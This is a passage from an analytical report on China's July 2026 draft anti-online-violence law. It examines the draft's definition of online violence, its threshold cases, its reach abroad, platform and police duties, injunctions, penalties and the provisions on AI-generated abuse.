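| Part of the definition | 2024 Provisions | Draft law |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Information | Activities, including the posting of information |
| Target | Individuals | Individuals and organisations |
| Pattern | Collective posting | Concentrated or sustained conduct |
| Legal test | Illegal or harmful content | Infringement of lawful rights |
| Abusive content in both | Insults, defamation, incitement of hatred, threats, discrimination | The same |
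| Abusive content in only one | Accusation, ridicule and humiliation | Stirring up antagonism, prejudice |
| Effect on health | Necessary for accusation, ridicule, humiliation and discrimination | Not part of the definition |
| Privacy | A type of abusive content | A protected right, with a separate provision on publishing personal information |

#### Organisations as victims

The protection of organisations is new. Like the 2024 Provisions, the 2023 Guiding Opinions describe online violence as abuse aimed at individuals.

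Companies could already sue over online attacks, as the Henan judgment against a livestreamer shows. The Civil Code gives organisations rights to their name, reputation and honour, but it reserves rights to privacy and likeness for people. A company claiming to be a victim of online violence would therefore rely mainly on its right to reputation. The draft would also require platforms to look for such attacks and stop them.

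An official outline of the draft, published by 华尔街见闻 (2026), lists the definition first among seven points but doesn't explain why the definition includes organisations. A possible reason is in Article 4, which would forbid people to use online violence for marketing hype or unfair competition. This would cover a manufacturer that pays hundreds of accounts to spread lies about a rival's new car. Liu Yanhong told Cao after the draft appeared that online violence harms organisations as well as individuals.

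Article 2 protects every organisation against every form of online violence, with no special rule for large companies or public bodies. It could have protected organisations only against paid attacks by competitors, which are the strongest reason to include them.

#### Conduct as well as information

A definition based on published information, like the one in the 2024 Provisions, is a poor fit for private threats or for messages that are frightening mainly because they keep coming.

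The draft's definition would cover such a person. It also gives police, courts and schools a common term for an attack as a whole, which Liu Yanhong had wanted. Liu's 2023 article described online violence as collective, but the draft's provision on sustained harassment does not require a group. That seems sensible, since one determined stalker may frighten a victim as much as a hundred strangers would.

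#### "Stirring up antagonism"

挑动对立, literally "provoking opposition", is the vaguest addition. Du translates it as "polarization" and Cao as "divisive content", while CMS seems to combine it with hatred as "content inciting hatred or hostility". These translations could lead to different decisions, because an article about unequal pay between men and women may be divisive without encouraging hostility.

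Courts have some experience with the crimes of insult and defamation, but the Guiding Opinions list no offence of stirring up antagonism. The rest of Article 2 limits what counts as stirring up antagonism, because the posts must also target an individual or organisation and infringe its rights. A general argument about men and women would not qualify. A campaign accusing a named employer of sexism is harder to judge, since it has a specific target and may well divide readers.

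#### What the drafters removed

The draft is narrower than the 2024 Provisions in other respects. It no longer lists accusation and ridicule, and it replaces the loose category of "harmful" content with a requirement that the conduct infringe someone's rights. A mocking but lawful review, which the Provisions could cover, should therefore not count as online violence under Article 2.

The list of abusive content still ends with 等, roughly "and so on", so a regulator could add ridicule back. The infringement requirement is the more dependable limit on what counts as online violence.

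### Where the threshold falls

#### One cruel post

If one user writes that a classmate is ugly and should disappear, and nobody repeats it, the post falls outside Article 2 because it is neither concentrated nor sustained, however much it hurts the victim. The victim would still have the older remedies for insult, including a civil claim.

It is less clear whether someone has carried out online violence if ten thousand people repost their post. The attack is concentrated, but the original poster wrote only one post and may not have organised anything. Article 2 defines the activity as a whole but doesn't specify when one participant has "carried out" online violence. Li Huaisheng, who heads an internet law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, told CCTV News that the draft aims at the "key few" who plan and incite attacks. Like the Guiding Opinions' focus on ringleaders,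 this leaves open how the rules apply to other participants.

#### A thousand critical comments

If a professor defends an unpopular policy and a thousand people separately reply that the argument is foolish, their replies should fall outside the draft's definition of online violence. The comments are concentrated and may be miserable to read, but harsh disagreement does not normally infringe a person's rights.

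Real pile-ons are usually more mixed. Li Bencan wrote in a 2025 article that much of the material in such attacks is emotional and either only weakly unlawful or not unlawful. If fifty of the thousand replies contain vicious insults, those fifty may amount to online violence while the other 950 remain criticism.

Article 13 would require a platform that found a *risk* of online violence to stop recommending the relevant information and take measures such as limiting its reach, before anyone had determined which replies were online violence. The professor's legitimate critics could lose much of their audience even though none of them met the definition. This seems the more likely harm to ordinary speech, because it requires no finding that anybody broke the law.

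#### A consumer campaign

Several hundred customers might post photographs of a broken heater under the same hashtag and urge others not to buy it. Their campaign would be concentrated, target an organisation and damage its reputation, but it would not be an infringement if the complaints were honest. Article 1025 of the Civil Code generally protects reporting and public scrutiny in the public interest, unless the speaker invents or distorts facts, fails to check seriously false material supplied by others, or uses insulting language.

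If one customer invents a story that the heater killed a child, it could be defamatory. Other customers may repeat it in good faith, which gives the company a reason to report the whole hashtag. The platform cannot easily check hundreds of stories, but it can see a sudden rise in posts and complaints. The law would be fairer to consumers if it required platforms to treat the false story separately from the genuine complaints, but Article 2 leaves this to whoever applies it.

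#### One person, several weeks

A man sends his former partner threatening messages every day for three weeks. This is the clearest of the four cases, because the draft expressly covers sustained intimidation and does not require a crowd or a public post. It is less clear whether two or three messages over a weekend would count.

Article 2 does not make clear whether separate acts by different people, months apart, add up to a sustained attack, even when the victim experiences them as one long ordeal. Li Cong (李聪, 2026) describes such a case in the Beijing News article *反网络暴力法征集意见收官*. A woman called Xiaoye was doxxed after a dispute between rival groups in an online game. In May 2024, someone used a photograph of her identity card as a profile picture and sent her threats. In January 2025, another user took her real name as a game ID and posted her identity card details in a public channel.

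#### Private information posted once

The draft's repeated use of "concentrated" creates a gap for doxxing. The draft refers to the *concentrated* publication of personal information, but a single post containing a person's address and identity number can put that person in danger immediately. A regulator might interpret one post with many details as concentrated, but the more natural reading requires repeated or widespread publication. The existing rules on personal information would still apply to the single post.

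Lawyers at Beijing's Qianqian law firm, which represents victims of online sexual abuse, considered asking the CAC to add the sharing of intimate images without consent to the draft's definition of online violence. According to Beijing News, one reason was to help people recognise it as online violence. For legal precision, they eventually proposed listing it elsewhere as a method of committing online violence. Wang Shuwen, one of the lawyers, thought this would also connect the conduct more clearly to the penalties.

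The proposal to add intimate images to Article 31's list of prohibited methods would make the law clearer, but it might not help someone whose former partner uploads one real image. The article forbids people to commit *online violence* by the listed methods, so a single upload would still have to meet the threshold of being concentrated or sustained. The same would be true of a single deepfake. An exception to the threshold for intimate images and dangerous personal data would solve the problem more directly.

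### Attacks from abroad

Article 3 applies the law to online violence carried out in China. It also makes organisations and individuals abroad answerable for online violence aimed at China. In mainland legislation, "abroad" (境外) usually includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan.

The law can apply because of where the attackers are or where the target is. If people in Shanghai attack a Chinese student in Paris, it applies because the attackers are in China. It also applies if someone in Toronto threatens a Shanghai resident every day for a month, because the target is in China. An attack by one Toronto resident on another would normally fall outside the law, even if both were Chinese citizens.

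Article 3 refers to online violence aimed at "the territory of the People's Republic of China", without specifying a victim there. CMS takes this to mean people or organisations in China, which fits the definition in Article 2. Zhu Wei, the communication-law researcher, told Du that the provision is also a warning to people abroad not to disrupt China's online order. The article does not mention online order, so Zhu's reading would extend it beyond its text.

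Article 2 of the police ministry's cybercrime bill covers Chinese citizens abroad, as well as foreign organisations and individuals who serve users in China, if their violations harm national security, the public interest or the rights of citizens and organisations. The draft law on online violence covers a narrower range of conduct but could apply to more people, because the attacker doesn't have to be a Chinese citizen or serve users in China. Human Rights Watch objected to the cybercrime bill's "abusive extraterritorial reach" four months before the CAC published the draft law on online violence.

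Article 3 would do little by itself to help victims identify attackers on foreign platforms. Wang Shuwen told Beijing News that these victims cannot get the identity behind an account through a police request, and often have to find the attackers themselves. The provision would probably matter most to people with ties to China, such as those who plan to return or have property there. They include many Chinese students and emigrants, who may have good reasons to criticise a company or public body in China.

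### The dispute over legitimate criticism

Zhi defended the definition, arguing that "concentrated or sustained" separates online violence from occasional incidents. Zhi also told CCTV News that the draft is meant to balance punishing abuse with protecting normal expression and public scrutiny. Article 2 partly supports Zhi's argument because it requires both a pattern of conduct and an infringement of rights.

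The pattern requirement protects isolated comments, but it gives less protection to public scrutiny, which often works because many people complain at once or one person keeps raising a subject. A journalist who publishes ten articles about a polluting factory has engaged in sustained conduct, and so has a parent who posts every week about unsafe food at a school. Both would have to rely on the infringement test for protection, and that test is much harder for a moderator to apply than a count of posts.

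Li Huaisheng advised people to avoid wanton abuse, malicious smears and invented facts, even when their everyday comments are biased. His advice closely follows the Guiding Opinions, but the draft's first four chapters, which contain the definition and the duties of platforms and government, do not repeat the Opinions' protection for criticism. Article 4 requires everyone who provides or uses online services to uphold "core socialist values" and respect social morality, which does not help critics know what is allowed.

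#### Fear of excessive deletion

Some supporters of the draft also had doubts about it. Wang Zhihao, who posts about pets, began campaigning against animal cruelty in early 2025. Wang then received abuse, sometimes along with waves of complaints against the account. Wang told Beijing News that platforms often responded by limiting or removing the posts about animal protection, while complaints about apparent animal cruelty had no effect.

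Wang welcomed the draft's clearer definition and stronger duties for platforms, but worried that, without detailed standards and limits on algorithms, platforms under pressure to comply would censor too much. Wang's experience also shows how attackers might exploit the law by mass-reporting a campaigner until an automated system treats the subject as dangerous.

HRIC (2026), a monthly report from Human Rights in China, gives other recent examples of this kind of moderation, although it does not discuss the draft. It summarises an essay by a blogger on the messaging app WeChat whose readers posted apparently harmless comments that broke the automated system's rules for no discernible reason. It also reports that censors deleted WeChat posts questioning why a dam in Guangxi had failed a year after an expensive safety upgrade. These cases give reason to doubt that moderators will leave critics'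 posts up when it is unclear whether they break the rules, though they don't show how platforms would apply Article 2.

#### Companies and public bodies

Article 2 does not limit "organisations" to private groups, so on its face the word could include a hospital, a state-owned company or a local government office. If hundreds of residents accused an office of corruption, it could argue that they were spreading rumours and stirring up antagonism in a concentrated attack on its reputation. An individual official could already make a similar claim under the 2024 Provisions, which protect individuals.

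The residents could argue that truthful accusations do not infringe reputation. This is a good legal defence, but it may come too late if the platform has already hidden the posts. They may also lack documents that prove corruption, which is often why people publicly ask for an investigation.

The drafters could protect organisations only against fabricated claims and paid attacks, which would still cover a manufacturer whose rival hires fake customers. They could also add the Guiding Opinions' protection for criticism to Article 2 and require moderators to apply it before they limit or delete a post.

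## July 2026: platform duties, victims' remedies and penalties

Most duties in the CAC's draft law fall on network service providers, which are mainly online platforms. These duties would begin before any abuse occurred and increase as an attack developed. Police and courts would usually become involved later.

Suppose a passenger films a bus driver refusing to let an elderly man off, then posts the clip without showing that the bus was between stops. By evening, thousands of strangers are insulting the driver, and a few are looking for her address.

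### Before the attack

Article 11 would require platforms to have systems for registration, content review, early warning and complaints, to publish their rules, and to set out each side's rights and duties in the user agreement. Article 12 would require them to obtain a user's real identity before letting that user post or send messages, though other users would not need to see the real name. Wang and Woo highlighted the identity requirement in their Reuters report on the draft.

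Chinese platforms have had to collect users' real identities since the Cybersecurity Law took effect in 2017. When strangers attacked Zheng Linghua online in 2022, the platform should therefore have had their details, but she had no way to get them and could not find out who the attackers were. Article 12 would not give victims a way to get these details.

Article 13 would keep the 2024 Provisions' requirements for a feature database, a sample library, an early-warning model and a mix of AI and human reviewers. Article 15 would also require each platform to adapt the CAC's classification standards to its own service, which is sensible because abuse in a livestream differs from abuse in a group chat.

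Article 14 would give users settings to block strangers or particular accounts, and to stop others from reposting or commenting on what they publish. These settings would be of little use to the bus driver if she had no account on the platform where the clip was spreading. The draft's alerts and notice-and-removal procedure are also written for "users". Even without an account, she could still complain under Article 36, which is open to anyone, or send a notice under the Civil Code.

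Article 24 covers the personal information used in doxxing. Data protection authorities would guide platforms in giving special protection to social, medical and location data that attackers might exploit. Police investigating a crime of online violence would also have to find out where the personal information came from and pursue whoever supplied it. Given the Beijing doxxing cases, this may be one of the more useful police duties in the draft.

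### When a risk appears

A platform would have to act as soon as it discovered a "risk" of online violence. Article 13 does not define the word or set a threshold, so a burst of angry comments under the bus clip might be enough.

#### No more promotion

The platform could no longer use recommendation algorithms or similar technology to push the relevant material. The clip could stay up, and people could still find it by searching or through accounts they follow, but the platform could not recommend it to strangers who had shown no interest in the driver.

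This duty answers a common complaint. Du quoted a user of the microblogging platform Weibo who wrote that platforms should share responsibility because they amplify many incidents by promoting them. Ending promotion goes against a platform's commercial interest, since an angry crowd brings traffic, and this is a good reason to make it compulsory. If the platform is wrong, ending promotion damages speech less than deletion does, although honest posts about the incident would also lose readers.

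Article 13 would also require the platform to warn users whose behaviour looked risky, limit the reach of posts or suspend updates. The platform would display a prominent risk label and remind people to be civil. The label might make some users more careful, but it could also draw attention to the dispute. If views, searches, comments or complaints rose sharply, the platform would have to report this to the authorities.

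#### Renewed identity checks

The platform would also have to re-verify the identities behind "abnormal" accounts, a term Article 13 also leaves undefined. It could use the national network identity authentication service or another method. This state-run service confirms to a website that a user is a real, identified person, so the website need not collect the user's identity card details.

The 2024 Provisions already included renewed checks. These could catch someone who had bought a batch of accounts registered in other people's names, because the buyer might be unable to pass a second check, but they would not deter someone willing to insult the driver from a genuine account.

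#### Telling the target

Article 14 would require platforms to alert users who are at risk and explain the available protections. If the risk might affect a child, an older person or a disabled person, or might lead to physical harm, financial loss or other serious consequences, the platform would also have to offer guidance and support, help switch on the protections, and report to the CAC, the police and other authorities. Platforms would have to report any leads they found on a crime to the police.

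Livestreaming, audio, video and social networking services would also have to offer a mode for minors that lets guardians easily receive warnings about online violence and see how the child is using the service. Article 14 makes no exception for children who have reason to fear telling their parents, such as a teenager under attack over a secret relationship.

### Once the platform finds abuse

Article 16 would require a platform that found online violence information to immediately stop transmitting it. The platform could delete or block the post, disable links to it, limit the account's functions or ability to earn money, or close the account. It would have to keep records and report to the CAC and other authorities.

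Accounts that organised or incited abuse, or used it for marketing, would also be blacklisted and banned from registering again. Zhao Jingwu, an associate professor of law at Beihang University, told 央视新闻 that this ban was one of the draft's increased duties for platforms. The CAC's November 2022 notice already contained a similar ban, as 新民周刊 reported, but no fine to enforce it.

#### Evidence

Fast deletion can destroy evidence a victim needs in court. Article 17 would therefore require platforms to promptly save abusive content and its view, comment and repost counts, and to give users a quick way to collect evidence. The counts matter because, under the 2023 Guiding Opinions, whether the state prosecutes depends partly on how widely the abuse spread.

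A platform's records could show how many people a post reached before it disappeared, while a victim's screenshot shows only what one person saw at one moment. Article 17 does not set a period for keeping these records, so a victim who takes a year to feel ready to sue might find that the platform has already deleted them.

#### Complaints and corrections

Under Article 18, a user who suffered online violence could tell the platform to delete or block the material, and the platform would have to take necessary measures promptly. This is close to the Civil Code's notice-and-takedown procedure. The main difference is that Article 36 would require platforms to prioritize complaints involving minors, disabled people and similar groups, and to tell complainants the outcome. Neither article sets a deadline in hours or days, although most of the harm from an online attack often occurs on the first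 day.

Article 19 would make platforms correct false or misleading online violence information, keep records and report it. The CAC's 2022 rules on deep synthesis already placed a similar duty on providers of AI tools, and the draft would extend it to falsehoods of every kind. For the bus driver, a correction explaining that the bus was between stops might help more than deletion, because thousands of people had already seen the clip. Article 27 would have government departments issue their own clarifications when a falsehood has spread widely and caused serious social harm.

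#### Influencers and their agencies

Article 33 of the draft would forbid operators of influential public accounts from using their influence to carry out, organise or incite online violence. They would also have to manage the comments and groups attached to their accounts. A celebrity blogger who reposted the bus clip with a neutral caption could therefore be at fault for ignoring followers' comments on it.

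Many Chinese influencers work through agencies, which the draft calls multi-channel distribution organisations. Article 34 would require an agency to act against a signed account that engaged in online violence, for example by suspending its income or ending the contract. If the agency itself was behind the attack, the platform would have to act against both the agency and its accounts, up to removing them, and report to the provincial internet regulator.

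### Very large platforms

Article 21 applies to platforms with huge numbers of users or a significant influence on them. They would have to run a rapid-response system for online violence, assess their risks regularly and publish an annual report open to public scrutiny. The largest social networks would clearly qualify, but because the article gives no user numbers, the operator of a popular gaming forum might not know whether the duties apply.

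Article 21 does not prescribe the contents of the annual report, so a platform could comply by publishing a large removal total like those the CAC publishes after its campaigns. Such a total would reveal little about how victims fared. The report could be valuable if it showed how many complaints the platform received, how long it took to answer them and how many of its decisions it reversed on appeal.

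### What the draft adds to the 2024 Provisions

Much of the chapter on platforms writes duties from existing lower-level rules into law. The newer parts mostly cover how posts spread and what happens after a platform acts.

| Stage | Already in the 2024 Provisions | Added or strengthened in the draft law |
|---|---|---|
| Before an attack | Real-name registration, feature database, sample library, warning model | Special protection for social, medical and location data |
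| When a risk appears | Renewed identity checks, warnings, traffic limits, reports of sudden growth | Ban on algorithmic promotion, visible risk labels, the national identity service named as a way to check accounts |
| When the platform finds abuse | Urgent action, help with saving evidence, reports of serious cases to the police | Correction of falsehoods, appeals against account penalties |

The CAC's July 2023 draft of the Provisions already called for platforms to report regularly on their work. The special duties of very large platforms also go further than this, because a regular risk assessment would make these companies examine how their own services help attacks grow. For instance, a platform might find that its trending list turns local disputes into national ones.

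### What the police would do

Under Article 26, a victim in physical danger could call the police, who would have to come promptly, stop the unlawful conduct and investigate. Article 39 would require police who receive other reports of online violence to collect evidence, open an investigation under the existing rules and give the victim necessary support. If they found that the case suited a private prosecution, they would have to tell the victim about the right to bring one.

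The last duty is modest but useful, because someone the police turn away may not know that a criminal court could still hear the case. But it does not stop officers from using private prosecution to pass the work back to the victim.

#### Written warnings

Article 40 would let police give an attacker a written warning when the law does not call for a public security penalty such as detention. The warning would identify the attacker, describe the facts, prohibit further online violence and state the legal consequences. Li Huaisheng, the internet law scholar, told CCTV News that such warnings would cover minor abuse that currently goes unpunished.

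Article 40's wording closely follows China's 2015 Anti-Domestic Violence Law, which created the same kind of warning for violent family members. But the 2015 law requires police to give the victim a copy of the warning, and Article 40 does not. Unlike a woman threatened by her husband, the bus driver may know her attackers only by their account names. Police could identify and warn one of them without her learning who it was, which would leave her no closer to suing.

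A warning might still help her. Some people who join a pile-on would probably stop once they realised the police knew who they were. If the abuse continued, the warning would also be an official record of the earlier abuse, which could help show that the conduct was sustained.

The warning also poses risks for the person who receives it, because an officer could issue one without a judge's approval and Article 40 provides no way to challenge it. Someone who had persistently criticised a company might get a police document declaring the criticism to be online violence. The police ministry's cybercrime bill reserves similar warnings for police at city level or above. Article 40 has no such limit, which would make its warnings quicker for victims to obtain but easier for local officials to misuse.

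### Private prosecutions and damages

Article 41 would require courts to open a private prosecution promptly if it met the conditions for acceptance. Courts can already ask the police to help with evidence, and the article would require them to do so when the judge finds that a victim has real difficulty producing it. This would matter to victims who know their abusers' account names but not their identities.

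Prosecutors could also support lawsuits by minors, disabled people and similar groups, according to the newspaper Legal Daily. The victim would remain the claimant, unlike in the Hangzhou public-interest suit.

Xinhua reported that, under the draft, a person who suffered serious mental harm could claim damages for it. The Civil Code already gives victims this right in almost the same words, so the provision would mainly serve as a reminder to courts and victims that the right applies to online violence. The provision covers only natural persons and is one of the few in the draft that treat companies differently from people.

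The bus driver could find it hard to claim the money, because she would have to show that her mental harm was serious and that the defendants had caused it. If 3,000 people had each posted one insult, each defendant could argue that the other 2,999 insults alone would have made her just as ill. She would probably do better to sue the passenger who cut the clip and the blogger who made it famous.

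### The injunction in Article 37

Victims who need online abuse to stop quickly cannot wait for a trial, but courts have been reluctant to grant them personality-rights injunctions under Article 997 of the Civil Code. Article 37 of the draft would create a version of this injunction for online violence.

| | Civil Code, Article 997 | Draft law, Article 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Unlawful infringement of personality rights, under way or about to happen | Online violence that infringes personality rights, under way or about to happen |
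| Harm | Hard to repair unless someone stops the conduct promptly | The same |
| Platform's response | Not a condition | The platform has failed to take the measures the law requires |
| Where to apply | Left to general rules of procedure | A basic-level court where the applicant lives, where the respondent lives or does business, or where the infringement took place |
| Court's response to an application | Not specified | It must accept the application |
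| Applying for someone else | Not specified | Guardians, close relatives, schools and certain other bodies may apply if the victim cannot |
| Enforcement | Not specified | The court enforces the order, with help from the police and other departments |

Applying for the order would be easier. A victim could go to her local court instead of one near an attacker in another province, and the court could not turn away an application that met the conditions. A school could apply for a pupil, and a women's federation could apply for someone too frightened to do so herself. Police help would also make the order easier to enforce.

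An accepted application can still be refused. Under Article 37, the victim would also have to show that the platform had failed to act as the law required, a condition that Article 997 lacks. If the platform had deleted 400 insulting posts but 50 new ones appeared every hour, it could argue that it had met its duties, and the driver might not qualify even though she was still under attack.

The condition is hard to apply to attacks that have not started, although both articles cover conduct that is about to happen. If a former partner is threatening to post a private photograph tomorrow, the platform can hardly have failed to remove it, unless the platform ignored the threat itself. Article 997 of the Civil Code would be the better choice for that victim, and nothing in Article 37 prevents its use.

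新民周刊 noted that it often makes more sense to ask the platform first. Article 37 would make this a legal requirement, which would spare courts complaints that a moderator could settle quickly. But judges might start to expect proof of this step in every online case, including those brought under Article 997.

#### Time and anonymous attackers

Article 37 sets no deadline for a decision. The drafters evidently drew on the domestic violence law here too, because the list of people who may apply on a victim's behalf and the rule on police help both resemble its provisions on protection orders. But that law gives courts 72 hours to decide, or 24 hours in an emergency. The lack of a deadline in Article 37 is hard to justify, since slowness was one of the main complaints about Article 997.

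It is also unclear how a court would handle an attacker known only by an account name. Article 37 refers to a "respondent" but does not require the platform to identify that person. The article does not specify whether the court could direct its order at the platform, which would often be the quickest way to stop the abuse.

On balance, Article 37 would make an injunction easier to ask for and to enforce, but not clearly easier to obtain. Dropping the condition about the platform, waiving it in emergencies, or setting a 72-hour deadline would each help victims more than the rest of the article does.

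### Penalties for companies and staff

CMS describes a graduated scale of penalties that depends on the nature and seriousness of the violation:

- **Companies** could receive warnings, lose their illegal gains or pay fines. The authorities could also suspend the relevant business, close a website or app, or revoke permits and business licences.
- **Companies in the most serious cases** would face fines of 2 million to 10 million yuan, or about $296,000 to $1.5 million.
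- **Staff directly responsible** could be fined individually, up to 1 million yuan in the most serious cases.

Du says the top band would apply when a company broke the law with "particularly serious impacts or consequences". Neither Du nor CMS gives the amounts of the smaller fines or says which duties they apply to. The size of a fine would depend heavily on the violation's consequences. For example, if two platforms each took three days to remove the same kind of abuse, and the victim died in one case but recovered in the other, the platform in the first case could face a far larger fine.

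The CAC's July 2023 draft rule also tied fines to the harm done, but the minimum fine in the 2026 draft's top band is ten times the maximum China Daily reported from the 2023 draft.

Ten million yuan is a small sum for China's biggest internet companies, and the Cybersecurity Law, as amended in 2025, already allows fines on this scale for leaving prohibited information online. Closing an app, even for a few weeks, would hurt them much more. The personal fines may also change behaviour, because a head of moderation who could be fined up to 1 million yuan has a strong reason to demand more reviewers. That maximum is five times what managers would face under the police ministry's cybercrime bill.

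### Penalties for attackers and their helpers

The draft would impose heavier punishment, within the law, on people who organise, plan, incite or help online violence, Xinhua reported. CCTV News (央视新闻) reported that the same would apply to people who attack minors, disabled people and other vulnerable groups. These provisions continue the approach of the Guiding Opinions, which also single out ringleaders.

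The draft defines help broadly. Article 32 would forbid anyone who knows about an attack to support it with server hosting, advertising, payment services, personal data, phone cards or online accounts. The knowledge requirement would protect a hosting company that does not know what a customer is doing. Someone who rents out 500 accounts would find it harder to claim ignorance, but prosecutors or regulators would still have to show that the person knew about the online violence, not just about spam.

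Ordinary participants could lose online privileges under Article 20, which would have platforms record violations in an account's credit rating and adjust the services that account receives. Li Huaisheng expects that some people who take part in online violence may be unable to register new accounts or work in related internet services. For someone who earns a living from livestreaming, such a ban could be worse than a fine.

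A credit system is useful because it can deal with thousands of people whom the police will never prosecute. But it also lets a company punish someone for months based on its own reading of one heated comment, so the quality of the appeal procedure matters a great deal.

### Would platforms remove too much?

Chinese scholars disagree about how much the law should demand of platforms. Zhao Jingwu argued on CCTV News (央视新闻) that the draft's main purpose is to move platforms from going through the motions to fully performing their duties. Zhao thinks they should not be able to avoid those duties by citing weak technology or too much information. Li Bencan, writing the year before about criminal liability, wanted to limit what the law can expect of platforms.

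Zhao has a point about the large companies. They can detect a copied song within seconds, so they should be able to notice 10,000 insults aimed at one person. Li's limit matters more in doubtful cases, because a moderator who has to judge sarcasm, dialect or an accusation that may be true will sometimes be wrong. If the law treats every missed post as a failure, the safe course for platforms is to delete anything doubtful.

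Under Article 22 of the draft, a platform that restricted or suspended an account over online violence would have to give the user its reasons and explain how to seek a remedy. The user could appeal to the platform, which would have to review the case promptly and, if the appeal succeeded, lift the restriction or suspension immediately.

This is a real protection, but it has gaps. It covers measures against accounts, so a user whose post was removed or reached fewer people might not get an explanation. The company that made the decision would also judge the appeal. Article 22 sets no deadline either, so a platform could restore a comment on current news long after it has lost most of its relevance.

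Appeals also cannot remove platforms' incentive to over-delete. A platform risks a fine of up to 10 million yuan if it leaves up abuse that ends in tragedy, but if it wrongly silences a critic, it would normally only have to reverse the decision when the critic appealed. The draft's early measures push platforms away from the greater tolerance that 新民周刊 urged in 2023 for remarks in the grey area and for people who merely follow the crowd.

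### The dispute over identity checks and monitoring

Human Rights Watch had already objected to new checks on abnormal accounts in the police ministry's cybercrime bill, and the same objection applies to the identity checks in Article 13 of the draft law.

Supporters can reply that people are already registered under their real names, so a second check gives the platform little information that it should not have. The national service could improve privacy, because a platform that relies on it need not store another copy of someone's identity card, leaving less data for doxxers to steal. The draft also allows "other methods", so the national service is not compulsory.

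These replies address company leaks better than state surveillance. A check through a government system could create a record that a person's account looked abnormal during a particular controversy. If a nurse who hadn't posted in years wrote about deaths at her hospital, an algorithm might well flag her account as abnormal. She could then be asked to prove her identity when she most feared being identified, and might delete the post instead.

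At least five of the draft's articles would also require platforms to report to the authorities. The earliest report could come when a topic that the platform considers risky suddenly attracts more views or comments. These reports would help police reach victims in danger, and regulators would also learn which arguments were gaining attention, including those about a local government or a powerful company.

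Limits on the use of these reports would address much of the concern. The law could require a platform to have evidence of a threat to a particular person before it rechecked anyone's identity. It could also require officials to use the results only to deal with online violence. Articles 12 and 13 contain neither restriction. Article 22 would not help the nurse, because it allows appeals against account penalties but not identity checks.

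## July 2026: how the draft treats AI-generated abuse

Most duties in the draft law apply regardless of how the attacker made the material. A platform that found a humiliating video in a mass attack would have to delete or otherwise deal with it whether someone had filmed it, edited it by hand or generated it with AI. Only a few short clauses are specific to AI, but foreign coverage emphasized them. The Indian news site ThePrint ran Wang and Woo's Reuters report under a headline about "AI-enabled abuse", and The Next Web's *China drafts cyberbullying rules that reach AI-generated abuse* (2026) described the AI provisions as the timely part of the draft. Articles 8, 13 and 31 mention AI, and Article 32 could also apply to companies that supply AI tools, though it does not mention AI.

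### What the AI clauses would require

#### Article 13(3): platforms

In the CAC's text, the third paragraph of Article 13 adds duties on AI to the general duties to monitor for online violence and respond to risks. Platforms would have to strengthen their work against people who use AI to make, copy, publish or spread online violence information, or to commit online violence in other ways. They would have to apply the state's labelling rules and improve their ability to trace abusive material. A platform that found a risk of such AI use would have to take "corresponding measures", trace the information and report to the authorities.

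The draft's word "strengthen" is too vague to enforce easily, and labelling is already compulsory, so the practical addition is tracing. CCTV News (央视新闻) included tracing in its summary of platforms' duties but left out labelling.

Article 13(3) does not specify what the platform must trace the material back to. The source could be the account that first posted it, the platform it came from, the AI service that generated it, or the person who used that service. A platform can usually find the first account in its own records. It needs help from other companies to identify the others, and the article gives it no right to demand their records.

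A "risk" would be enough to trigger tracing, as it would be for the limits on recommendation. Starting early helps victims because records are fresh and the original post may still be online. But a platform could also trace the maker of an AI-generated cartoon about a mayor because the comments beneath it had turned nasty.

#### Article 31(4): everyone

Article 31 would forbid all organisations and individuals to use AI, including generative technology and personalised recommendation, to make, copy, publish or spread online violence information. This is the fourth method of committing online violence that the article prohibits.

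Because the list includes making, a person who generated a fake video and gave it to others to post could break the rule without posting anything. Generating the video would not be enough by itself, because Article 2 defines online violence information by its *concentrated* posting. A video that stays on its maker's phone therefore falls outside the draft. The Generative AI Measures are stricter, since they already forbid users to infringe someone's likeness or reputation when generating content.

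Article 31(4) mainly covers people who create fakes and people who run automated accounts. It may not cover someone who reposts an AI-generated video by hand, because it isn't clear that this person has used AI to spread it. Article 4's general ban on online violence could still apply to them, so the gap is small.

Personalised recommendation is an odd item on the list, because ordinary users do not control it. It would cover a marketing firm that paid to show a smear to the victim's colleagues. Read literally, it would also cover a platform whose system recommends a humiliating video to a million people. The platform would then break Article 31(4) with the first recommendation, although the second paragraph of Article 13 requires it to stop only after discovering a risk. The drafters probably did not mean this, and they could rule it out by requiring intent.

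Neither article defines AI. Many photo editors now include AI functions, so two nearly identical fakes could be classified differently because their makers used different editing functions.

#### Article 32: people who help

Article 32 would forbid anyone from knowingly supporting another person's online violence. Its examples of technical support, according to Cao, are internet access, server hosting, data storage and communications transmission. The list doesn't include AI models, but it is open-ended, and the article also covers other kinds of help. It would probably apply to a business that made face-swapped videos to order for a group it knew was attacking someone.

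The knowledge requirement protects most operators of general-purpose tools, because the operator of an image generator with millions of users does not normally know why one of them wants a picture. The operator could less easily claim ignorance if a victim had sent it the picture, links to the attack and the account responsible. Article 32 does not specify whether such a complaint is enough to establish knowledge, which matters because complaints can be mistaken or malicious.

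#### Articles 8 and 13(1): AI as a detector

The draft also promotes the use of AI against online violence. Under Article 8, the state would encourage research and technical standards for dealing with online violence, and the use of AI to improve that work. Similarly, the amended Cybersecurity Law has supported the use of AI to improve network security since January 2026, according to Huanqiu. Article 13(1) would require platforms to combine AI and big data with human review, as the 2024 Provisions already do.

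A fabricated video of a woman undressing may contain no abusive words, so a filter trained on insults would miss it. To catch it, the platform would need to recognise signs of AI generation, notice that the video shows a real person and take her complaint seriously.

Article 13(1) sets no standard of accuracy and does not require a person to check each automated decision. Under Article 13(3), a false alarm could not only hide a post but also start a trace and put a user's name in a report to the authorities.

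### How much of this is new

Three sets of CAC rules already regulate much of what the draft covers. The fines in the table come from *反网络暴力法征求意见，要求平台建立网暴监测识别机制* (An Ranran 安然然, 2026), an article in the business news outlet Yicai. It reports that platforms could be fined up to 2 million yuan, or up to 10 million if the consequences were particularly serious.

| Provision | Who is bound | Trigger | Duty | Penalty |
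|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft law, Article 13(3) | Network service providers | A risk of AI-made abuse; labelling applies regardless | Label, trace, take "corresponding measures", report | Probably the general platform fines, up to 2 million or 10 million yuan |
| Draft law, Article 31(4) | Everyone | Using AI to commit online violence | Not to do so | Depends on the conduct; heavier for organisers and inciters |
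| Draft law, Article 32 | Everyone | Knowing that someone else is committing online violence | Not to support it | Heavier punishment for helping |
| Draft law, Articles 8 and 13(1) | The state; network service providers | None; the duties are continuous | Encourage AI detection; use it alongside human reviewers | None for Article 8; probably the general platform fines for Article 13(1) |
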